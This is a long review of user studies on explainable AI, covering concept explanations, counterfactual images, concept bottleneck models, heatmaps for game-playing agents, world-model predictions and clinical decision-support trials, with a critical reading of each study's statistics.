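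Someone who recognises every concept could still misunderstand the model, because the weights depend on the labelled photographs that researchers use to calculate them. The explanation for one classifier's "hockey arena" answer listed a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with one collection of photographs, but a plaything and a road with another. A person could recognise the road in every photograph and learn little about how the classifier identifies hockey arenas.

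### The Two4Two experiment

Sixt and colleagues (2022) did check people's answers against what the model relied on. For the study, they built Two4Two, an image generator that draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has four blocks for a spine and four for legs. One pair of legs is always extended, while the other pair is further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The position of this second pair runs from 0 to 1, with Peekies going up to 0.52 and Stretchies starting at 0.48. Between those values, the two animals are equally likely, so the legs do not help to tell them apart.

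The researchers added two biases to the training images, one in the animals' colour and one in the shape of their blocks. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so learning the colours helped the network classify them. Away from that range, the colours gradually became evenly mixed, which made the bias hard for people to see. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but the shape added no information beyond what the legs provided. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

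When the researchers changed one attribute at a time to check what the network used, changes in leg position explained 93 per cent of the variation in how far the output moved, colour 75 per cent and shape 31 per cent. Background and posture each explained less than 1 per cent, so the correct answer was that only leg position, colour and shape were relevant.

Participants in the main study saw one of three displays of the same network. The baseline was the plain grid of 50 images sorted by the model's output. The second display used counterfactual images from the invertible network. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for image $x$, and $w$ holds the weights of the linear classifier that scores them, the counterfactual image is:

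$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big)$$

With step size $\alpha$, the score changes by exactly $\alpha\, w^{\top} w$. Each row of the display showed one animal changing as the score rose. The third display showed the unnamed concepts described earlier, with the relevant regions highlighted.

All 240 participants had to be fluent in English. They watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each right answer. They then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model and explained why. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed little effort or a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192. The table shows how often changing each attribute reversed the model's answer, and how often participants judged its relevance correctly.

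| Attribute | Model's answer reversed | Grid (71 people) | Counterfactual images (62 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 2.3–3.6% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
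| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Random answers would be right 50 per cent of the time, and calling everything relevant would score 60 per cent. The grid and counterfactual groups both did much better than either baseline, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.44). In an earlier study that tested only the grid, 43 people averaged 73.4 per cent, about seven points below the grid group in the main study. Scores for the same display can therefore vary between studies by more than the gap between the grid and counterfactual groups.

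The exclusions may also have made the counterfactual images seem more helpful than they were. The researchers excluded 18 of the 80 people who saw these images but only 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If some of the 18 had misunderstood because the display was confusing, the results after exclusion don't fully reflect that confusion.

The scoring also used a strict definition of relevance. Changing the shape of the blocks reversed the model's answer only slightly more often than bending or rotating the animal. Block shape counted as relevant because it pushed the output in a consistent direction, whereas the effects of posture were erratic. A participant who called posture relevant was therefore wrong by this standard, even though posture did affect the output.

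### Why the concepts misled people

On all five attributes, participants who saw concepts scored below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the display must have misled them. About 81 per cent said that the background mattered, and more than half said that the legs did not.

Participants' comments suggest that many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time. One participant reasoned that if leg position mattered, only the legs and the nearest blocks of the spine would be highlighted, but the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal. This natural way of reading a highlighted region does not work for leg position, which is a relation between distant parts of the body.

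Colour, shape and posture caused a different problem because they occupy the same part of the image. Another participant saw that the animal was highlighted and the background was not, and concluded that the cause could be colour, shape or rotation. The inference was sound, but the display gave no way to narrow down the cause any further. Colin and colleagues had blamed the same limitation when heatmaps failed on foxes.

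The concepts may also have contained too little information. Each of the five correlated weakly with the model's output (between 0.21 and 0.34), so alone it accounted for at most 12 per cent of the variation. The result is strong evidence against this way of finding and displaying concepts, but weaker evidence against concepts in general, because participants saw no named ones such as "blue" or "round blocks".

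Some mistakes came from how people reasoned about evidence, whichever display they saw. One person who used the grid rejected colour because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who expected a relevant attribute to fit every image missed the colour bias. Those who looked for tendencies did better, for instance by noting that Peekies were more likely to be blue, with exceptions. Real spurious correlations usually have exceptions too, so part of the difficulty would probably remain with a better visualisation.

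### Benefits and risks of counterfactual images

Counterfactual images made it easier to find the legs and the colour because each row showed the same animal changing. With the grid, people had to compare animals that differed in everything at once, and only 59 per cent noticed the colour bias.

They did worse on the background because its colour also changed slightly. The researchers measured the changes with a separate network trained to estimate each attribute. On a scale of roughly 0 to 1, the background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour and 0.66 for the legs. In their comments, 29 people said they saw no change in the background. Another 21 noticed one, of whom 12 concluded that the background mattered and 9 thought the change was too small to matter. People who see a counterfactual image must therefore judge how large a change must be to matter,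 and the display did not help them do this.

The gains on legs and colour and the loss on the background were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results need replicating. Participants also knew they were looking for relevant attributes and chose from a list of five, so the experiment does not show whether either display would lead someone to a bias that nobody had suggested.

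There is little other evidence on counterfactual images. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of papers that had tested them on people, since most user studies of counterfactuals used tables of data. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) reports one of the more positive results. People predicted whether a model's answer would be correct, and two kinds of counterfactual image helped them more than no examples or the same number of random examples. A fully automatic version, which used the model's attention to choose which objects to remove, gave no significant benefit. The value of a counterfactual image may therefore depend heavily on someone choosing a sensible change.

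*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports that counterfactual explanations of a model's confidence improved people's understanding in two studies. It found no evidence that visualisations of counterfactuals were easier to understand than counterfactual examples.

### Models that let people correct their concepts

Concept bottleneck models avoid the problem of unnamed concepts. Such a model first predicts whether each of a list of named concepts is present, then computes its answer from those predictions alone:

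$$y = f\big(g(x)\big)$$

Here $g$ turns the image into a list of concepts, such as a striped chest or a white throat, and $f$ turns the list into a label. If $g$ misses the striped chest, a user can switch that concept on and see whether the label changes. This is also a counterfactual explanation, but it changes the list of concepts, not the image. Most tests with people measure their decisions, not their understanding of the model.

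*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two early studies. In one, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that recommended moves based on the cards it was shown. They were divided into eight groups of 13. People who saw the recommended move and the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, agreed with the model and chose the best move more often than people who saw only the recommended move. Both differences were only just significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.036 and 0.042).

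Some players could also change the concepts with sliders. When they did, they agreed with the model on 86.7 per cent of moves, compared with 77.1 per cent when they did not, but their moves were not significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign of excessive trust. However, they counted a move as agreement if it matched any label the model gave, before or after a change, so a player who moved the sliders until the model recommended the move they already preferred would count as agreeing with it. When players used the sliders, their agreement with the model's first recommendation was 76.7 per cent, almost the same as on the other moves.

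In the second study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs of skin, with help from a model that was right about seven. The doctors made 93 changes to the model's concepts, only 14 of which altered its diagnosis. Their changes often made the concepts more accurate without making the diagnoses more accurate, which suggests that the model did not weigh the concepts as the doctors would. Every doctor could see and change the concepts, so the study cannot separate the effect of doing so from that of the model's diagnosis.

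### A larger test with emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, included the missing comparison groups in two studies. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure. In the second, 342 people judged which of two similar sparrow species a photograph showed, using six visible features.

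Each person classified ten items without learning whether they were right. One group had no help, one saw the model's label, and one saw both the label and the concepts the model had detected. A fourth group could also click on a concept to switch it on or off and see the new label. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten. Guessing would score 50 per cent and copying the model 80 per cent.

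| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without help, and the group given only the label did not. But the concept groups did not do significantly better than the label group, and they scored only two or three points above the score for copying the model. The comparison therefore shows that a label with concepts helps, but not that the concepts add anything to the label.

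Concepts did not clearly protect people from the model's mistakes on sparrows. Based on the overall figures, when the model was wrong, people without help were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for those who saw the label alone or with fixed concepts. People who could correct the concepts were right 60 per cent of the time. None of these differences was significant, since each person saw only two mistakes. On emails, fixed concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047).

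The sparrow study's comparison with unaided people has a further weakness. The researchers excluded 196 people for failing an attention check, and 130 of them were in the unaided group. To even out the groups, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random. Analysing only the first 400 recruits gave the same results, but the remaining unaided people may still have been unusually attentive.

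### What changed when people could correct the concepts

People mostly used the corrections as intended. For sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of the concepts the model had wrong and only 5 per cent of those it had right. For emails, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. It is easier to judge whether a chest is striped than whether an email has an "operational tone". Even two of the researchers initially agreed on only 74 per cent of the email concepts, compared with 90 per cent of the sparrow concepts.

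Participants classified sparrows correctly 88 per cent of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79 per cent when they had not. Changing a concept made no significant difference on emails. In each study, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding these people raised the sparrow group's accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent, just significantly better than the accuracy of people who saw the label alone (p = 0.049).

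This last comparison is no longer between random groups, because it excludes people who didn't click on concepts, and those who did may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement on emails, but it still raised the group's estimated odds of a right answer there from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without help. Carefulness could therefore explain much of the gain on sparrows.

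An additional analysis of the sparrow study tested whether wrong concepts made people reject correct labels. When people could not correct the concepts, each wrong one multiplied their odds of accepting a correct label by about 0.72. Someone who would otherwise accept 90 per cent of the correct labels would accept about 87 per cent with one wrong concept. When people could correct the concepts, wrong ones did not reduce acceptance.

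The difference between the two groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither effect was clearly different from zero on its own, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. The explanation is still plausible. If the model detects a white throat on a bird that plainly has none, users have a reason to doubt its label, although the label may be right because of the other five concepts. Switching the mistaken concept off lets users see whether the label depended on it.

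## Judging agents that play games or plan

An agent, such as a program that plays a video game or controls a robot, makes a long series of choices, each of which affects the situations that follow, whereas an image classifier gives one answer to each photograph. To understand an agent, people have to understand its policy, the rule that selects an action in every situation. Most of the agents in these experiments learned their policies through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, such as points in a game.

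Researchers can lay heatmaps over successive game screens, or pick out a few informative moments and show them as a short video. They can also draw the rewards the agent's network predicts for each action as bars. Some agents include a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and a decoder can turn its predictions into images.

### Heatmaps over game screens

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made heatmaps by occlusion, blurring small areas of the screen instead of covering them. The brightness at each point is

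$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi(I)$ is the list of the agent's raw scores for its possible actions on screen $I$, and $I'_{ij}$ is the same screen blurred around the point $(i,j)$.

To test the heatmaps on people, the researchers planted a flaw in an agent that played Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They trained two agents to copy an expert player and added a few extra pixels to the top of the screen. These pixels revealed the expert's most likely move to one agent but were random for the other, which served as the control. The researchers could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

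Thirty-one students watched videos of two agents, first without heatmaps and then with them, and were asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Control agent (correct) | Agent using the hint | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with heatmaps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

Picking one of the two agents at random would be right half the time. Most students who changed their answer said they had seen that the other agent relied on "the green dots", meaning the highlighted hint. Asked what that agent mainly used, 67.7 per cent chose the ball before seeing the heatmaps, and the same share chose the hint pixels afterwards.

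As in the husky and wolf study, no group watched the videos twice without heatmaps. This matters less here, because the two performances were nearly identical and a second look would hardly have revealed the hint. But the hint was easy to show with a heatmap, since it stayed in one place, away from the ball and bricks. About 21 students identified the hint pixels but only 18 chose the control agent, so at least three noticed the hint without drawing the right conclusion.

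Heatmaps are harder to interpret when researchers have not set up a known answer for them to reveal. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from their heatmaps that a strong Pong agent paid little attention to the ball for much of the game. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed such claims and listed this one among those that no experiment had tested.

### Heatmaps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared heatmaps with reward bars in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies suffered damage. Its network estimated six kinds of future reward separately and added them up:

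$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c=1}^{6} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the network predicts if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Each $Q_c$ is plotted as one bar, such as "enemy fort destroyed". The agent chooses the action with the highest total. The heatmaps showed how much the estimates depended on object properties such as health.

The 124 participants had never taken a course in AI. They attended two-hour laboratory sessions, and the researchers randomly assigned each session to heatmaps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

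People who saw both reward bars and heatmaps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without heatmaps, also scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The difference between people who saw heatmaps and those who did not was not significant (p = 0.086).

Part of the benefit may come from how the researchers graded the descriptions. One of the four main points they looked for was that the agent tried to maximise its score, and they had told participants that the bars predicted its future score. Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen the bars.

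The bars also showed that the agent's network overestimated the penalty for harming allies. It did so because the agent had sometimes attacked them at random during training. Only eight people noticed the overestimate, all of whom had seen the bars. Noticing it is better evidence of understanding, since nobody had planted the flaw or told participants about it.

Predictions did not clearly improve. They varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group got better over time. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but if the four groups were ranked at random, the same pattern would still occur in about one of 14 decisions.

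Participants' comments and timings are stronger evidence of overload. On one of those three decisions, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, which objects were enemies and how much health they had, and predicted incorrectly. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

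### Choosing which moments to show

A heatmap explains a single decision, so someone has to choose which decisions to show. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether that choice matters more than the heatmap. They trained three Pac-Man agents. One had the game's normal rewards, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

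The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play and made short videos of five moments, with some play before and after each. Some videos showed random moments. The others showed important ones, where importance was the gap between the agent's two highest-rated actions:

$$I(s) = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ is the action with the highest predicted reward and $a_2$ is the runner-up. A large gap means the agent predicts much less reward from any action other than $a_1$. The selection method also skipped moments that looked too similar to those already chosen.

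The 133 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw random or important moments, with or without heatmaps. For each agent, they described its strategy and picked, from six objects, up to three that mattered most to it. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. Guessing would identify the better player 50 per cent of the time.

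| Moments shown | Heatmaps | Chose the better agent | Object score, all three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Without heatmaps, important moments led to significantly better results than random ones on both tasks. Adding heatmaps made no significant difference on either task. With random moments, heatmaps seemed to help people choose the better agent (p = 0.062) but lowered their object score. The p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would weaken the evidence for the gain, leaving it about as strong as the evidence for the loss.

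Heatmaps may have helped people describe strategies when the video showed important moments. The average score for descriptions rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people realised that the agents relied on the area immediately around Pac-Man.

Most participants said they had based their answers on how the agents played. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their descriptions of the agents mentioned the heatmaps, and even fewer of the reasons they gave for their comparisons did. One participant wrote that the green highlights "didn't seem to help much". In pilot studies, some people took scattered highlighting as a sign of a good agent that considered more information, although the agent had not yet learned what mattered.

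### Working out an agent's goal

A later experiment also found that people learn more from watching an agent play than from heatmaps. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. On each question, 100 participants saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and chose its goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

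Each participant answered four questions with each kind of explanation. They answered correctly 53.0 per cent of the time with a video of the agent playing from a similar situation in its training, and 34.9 per cent with a description and chart of the rewards its network predicted over the next 40 steps. They scored 28.7 per cent with a sentence stating the agent's next action and 22.5 per cent with a heatmap.

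Predicted future rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because only that agent expected negative rewards. With heatmaps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, yet participants were confident or very confident in 47 per cent of their answers. Nobody saw the game screen without an explanation, so the study ranks the explanations but does not show how much each one helped.

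### Showing what a world model predicts

Agents that plan can give people something more specific to check, because they use a world model to predict the results of possible actions. People can compare those predictions with what is possible. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) displayed such predictions as diagrams, up to two moves ahead, for an agent that played a strategy game.

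Five people who had developed the system or designed the agent spent about four hours examining games the agent had lost. They found predictions that broke the game's rules, such as a damaged base regaining health. The team then wrote a program to look for the same error and found it just before the end of four of six lost games. The study had no comparison group, and these users knew the system unusually well. Impossible predictions are also easier to spot than possible ones that turn out to be wrong.

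Seeing an agent's predictions may not be enough for people to find its faults. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, gave all participants a full explanation of a similar agent's reasoning. One group also followed a structured review, adapted from a US Army debriefing method, in which they recorded what should have happened, what did happen and why. On average, people in this group were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as those who did not use the review.

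Controlled tests of images decoded from a world model are extremely rare. The clearest example is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025). Their agents made coffee in a game where the recipe might call for lava or milk from a cow. The researchers trained the agents in a fixed environment so that they would struggle when anything changed.

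An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Singh and colleagues added a second network that works backwards:

$$\text{forward: } P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{backward: } P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. Suppose the agent walks past the stove it should have used. The forward model predicts the result of using the stove, and the backward model then estimates what the game should have looked like beforehand for the agent to choose that action. A decoder turns the estimate into an image.

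The 70 participants watched agents fail in four scenarios and saw four snapshots from each. For 37 participants, each snapshot also came with a generated image. All participants identified the problem by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

| What the researchers changed | Correct without generated images | Correct with generated images |
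|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 33.3% | 86.5% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| Removed an essential object | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| All four | 26.5% | 64.9% |

The improvement was large and statistically significant in every scenario. But participants could get the right answer by spotting the difference between the two images. An ordinary picture of the agent's training environment might have worked just as well, but no group saw one. The study shows that the images helped people find what had changed, but not that people could predict what the agent would do next.

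People who saw the generated images also reported more trust (p = 0.034), even though the agents failed every time. At least one trust question referred to "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the error report instead of the agent.

### Robots and cars

Newer robot systems can produce video of what their world models predict, but researchers have mostly tested how accurate the video is. *GreenWAM* (2026) displays a robot's predictions each time the robot plans its next movements. The predictions closely matched what happened in successful runs in familiar scenes, but differed from what the robot did in a failed run in an unfamiliar scene. *MinD* (2025) gives examples in which predicted video showed a failed grasp before it happened, and suggests using such predictions as a warning.

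Predicted video can also hide failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) asked people to watch generated videos of robots and judge whether each task had succeeded, then compared their answers with a simulation. Existing world models often showed the robot completing a task after a grasp that had actually failed. The study evaluated the models and did not test whether viewers understood the robot.

The decoder can add its own errors. *LePlanner* (2026) trains its decoder after the rest of the system, solely so that people can inspect the predictions. In one environment, the decoder reproduced images so accurately that the paper attributes visible errors to the world model. In another, the images were good enough to locate the objects, but blur in them was not reliable evidence about the world model. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), a block appeared in the wrong place,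 and the paper attributes this error to the decoder.

Studies of driving displays have focused on passengers' experience. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *What's Happening* that a bird's-eye view combined with spoken and written explanations raised average trust by over 8 per cent. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), earlier research found that showing a car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. These results do not show whether passengers could tell when the car was about to make a mistake.

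### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would ask people to predict what an agent will do in new situations, including whether it will fail. Studies of other kinds of explanation already use parts of this design. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) taught people how two simulated robots behaved, then tested their predictions in unfamiliar settings. It replaced recognisable features such as mud with coloured shapes so that participants could not rely on common sense. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked people what would happen several steps later in a strategy game and included a control group. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) asked people separately what a robot would do next, how confident they were in their answer and how much they trusted the robot.

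To test decoded predictions, researchers should show one group only the agent's behaviour and a second group the behaviour with the predicted images. A third group should see the behaviour with equally realistic images from a different moment or model, to check whether the content of the predictions matters. Researchers should also check that changing a prediction changes the agent's action, since an agent may produce a video of the future without using it to choose what to do.

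The test should include cases where the world model is wrong. The results should show separately how often people miss real failures and how often they predict failures that do not occur. If a robot is about to drop a cup but the predicted video shows it safely on the table, people who see the video may do worse than people who see only the robot.

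## Trials in which people decide with a model's help

In most practical uses, people are given a model's output, rather than having to predict it, and then make their own decision, such as whether a mole is cancerous. Trials of these decisions come closest to real work, but they provide the least evidence about how well people understand the model.

### Following advice and judging it

Suppose a person diagnoses 70 per cent of moles correctly and a model diagnoses 83 per cent correctly. By copying every answer, the person gains 13 percentage points without looking at the moles or at any explanation. To find out whether people can judge the advice, researchers have to separate the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong:

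$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_R + (1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

Here $\Delta$ is the overall change in people's accuracy when they have the model's help, and $p$ is the share of cases in which the model is right. $\Delta_R$ is the change in those cases, and $\Delta_W$ is the change in the rest. Copying the model's answers makes $\Delta_R$ positive and $\Delta_W$ negative. Compared with the same advice without an explanation, a useful explanation should reduce the loss when the model is wrong without reducing the gain when it is right.

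If the model is usually right, the overall figure mostly reflects $\Delta_R$ and can hide serious overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but it used only cases where the model's advice was correct. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the model would have produced the same result.

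### Guessing ages

Chu and colleagues compared good and bad heatmaps while keeping the model's advice the same. They randomly assigned 1,058 participants to 13 conditions, and each participant judged about ten photographs. The model had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half of the photographs and less accurate on the other half.

The genuine heatmaps came from integrated gradients and mostly marked the eyes and wrinkles. A second set was random blobs, and a third came from a flawed model that had learned to use background brightness. All three groups saw predictions from the model without this flaw, so only the heatmaps differed. The table shows the average error in years, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

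| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) |
| Model's guess | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) |
| Model's guess and genuine heatmap | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) |
| Model's guess and flawed model's heatmap | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) |
| Model's guess and random blobs | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) |
| Model's guess, presented as coming from "Pat" | 8.0 (7.6–8.5) |
| Range of the model's top three guesses | 8.0 (7.4–8.5) |

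The model's own guesses were off by 8.5 years, so people who saw them did about as well as if they had copied them. None of the heatmaps made a significant difference. The genuine heatmaps helped no more than giving the model a name, a cartoon face and a reminder that it was not perfect.

The trial had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one year between two conditions, so a large effect on accuracy is unlikely. The result for trust is less precise. No heatmap significantly changed how closely people's guesses followed the model's, even when the model's guess was poor. But given the data, genuine heatmaps could still have brought guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the model's, and random ones could have pushed them up to 1.48 years further away. Effects of that size would be 30 to 40 per cent of the average distance between people's guesses and the model's.

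Participants' comments suggest that many judged the model by its answers. One person noticed that the random map was poor at finding facial features, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

Seeing heatmaps without the model's guess did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Another group received a summary that the researchers wrote after looking through 200 heatmaps. It told them to look mainly around the eyes and at lines on the face. This group's error was 1.2 years lower than that of unaided people, compared with 1.8 years lower for people who saw the model's guess. The heatmaps may therefore have contained some useful information that participants could not extract by themselves.

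### Heatmaps as protection against a biased model

In medicine, regulators have suggested explanations as a safeguard, since a clinician who sees that a model is relying on the wrong thing can ignore its output. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. They answered yes or no to whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so random answers would be right half the time.

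Each clinician first assessed two patients without a model. They then assessed six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The Hospitalist reports that clinicians also assessed a ninth patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

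Malcom and Smith describe one of the biased models in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common at that age but not a sign of pneumonia. The table shows how much clinicians' accuracy changed from their unaided 73.0 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

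| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good, and heatmaps did not significantly reduce that harm. The heatmaps' estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore rules out full protection against the biased model's harm, but not moderate protection.

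Without heatmaps, the loss was mostly in specificity, as clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Explanations did little to change this. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. She said in Malcom and Smith's article that clinicians must understand what an explanation means. A machine-learning researcher may take a highlighted rib as a reason to ignore the model, but a clinician could see a poorly drawn picture attached to a sound diagnosis. The participants were younger than average and answered an online survey, so clinicians might behave differently with real patients.

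### Dermatologists and melanoma

Explanations could work better if they used terms doctors already know. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a classifier on 3,611 images in which dermatologists had marked features such as grey patterns or white lines. It diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two features of melanoma. Its explanation names the features and outlines them on the image. Dermatologists who advised on the design had complained that ordinary heatmaps covered the mole.

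In the trial, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles first alone, then with the classifier's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations and a confidence score as well. The researchers measured their balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and harmless moles that they identified correctly. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| | Alone | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
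| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the classifier | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed when the classifier was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The classifier's diagnoses improved the clinicians' accuracy, but adding explanations made no significant further difference (p = 0.34). The explanations significantly increased agreement with the classifier, though the 4.8-point rise in agreement with its mistakes was not significant (p = 0.126). There were only two possible diagnoses, so clinicians who agreed with a mistake were also wrong. When the classifier was wrong, clinicians were right about 37 per cent of the time without explanations and about 32 per cent with them.

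With explanations, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale. The paper reports increases of 12 per cent in confidence and 18 per cent in trust, which exaggerate the change. They probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. This method gives extra weight to low starting scores, since a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100 per cent but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50. Clinicians also always saw the explanations last, after diagnosing the same images, so familiarity could account for some of the extra confidence.

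Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining moles under magnification) tended to gain more from the explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.2). A group who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. Perhaps a phrase such as "pseudopods at the lesion margin" helps only people who can check for them.

A later trial of the same approach did find a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their balanced accuracy was significantly higher, by 2.8 percentage points, with explanations than with a standard classifier that gave none.

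A gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per person, but could matter over thousands of patients. The two results are compatible, since the 2024 trial's estimate was a gain of 0.9 points. If explanations of this kind help, the benefit is probably small and mainly for specialists. Participants also fixated on the images more often when they disagreed with the classifier or the mole was complex, which suggests they were not just copying the classifier.

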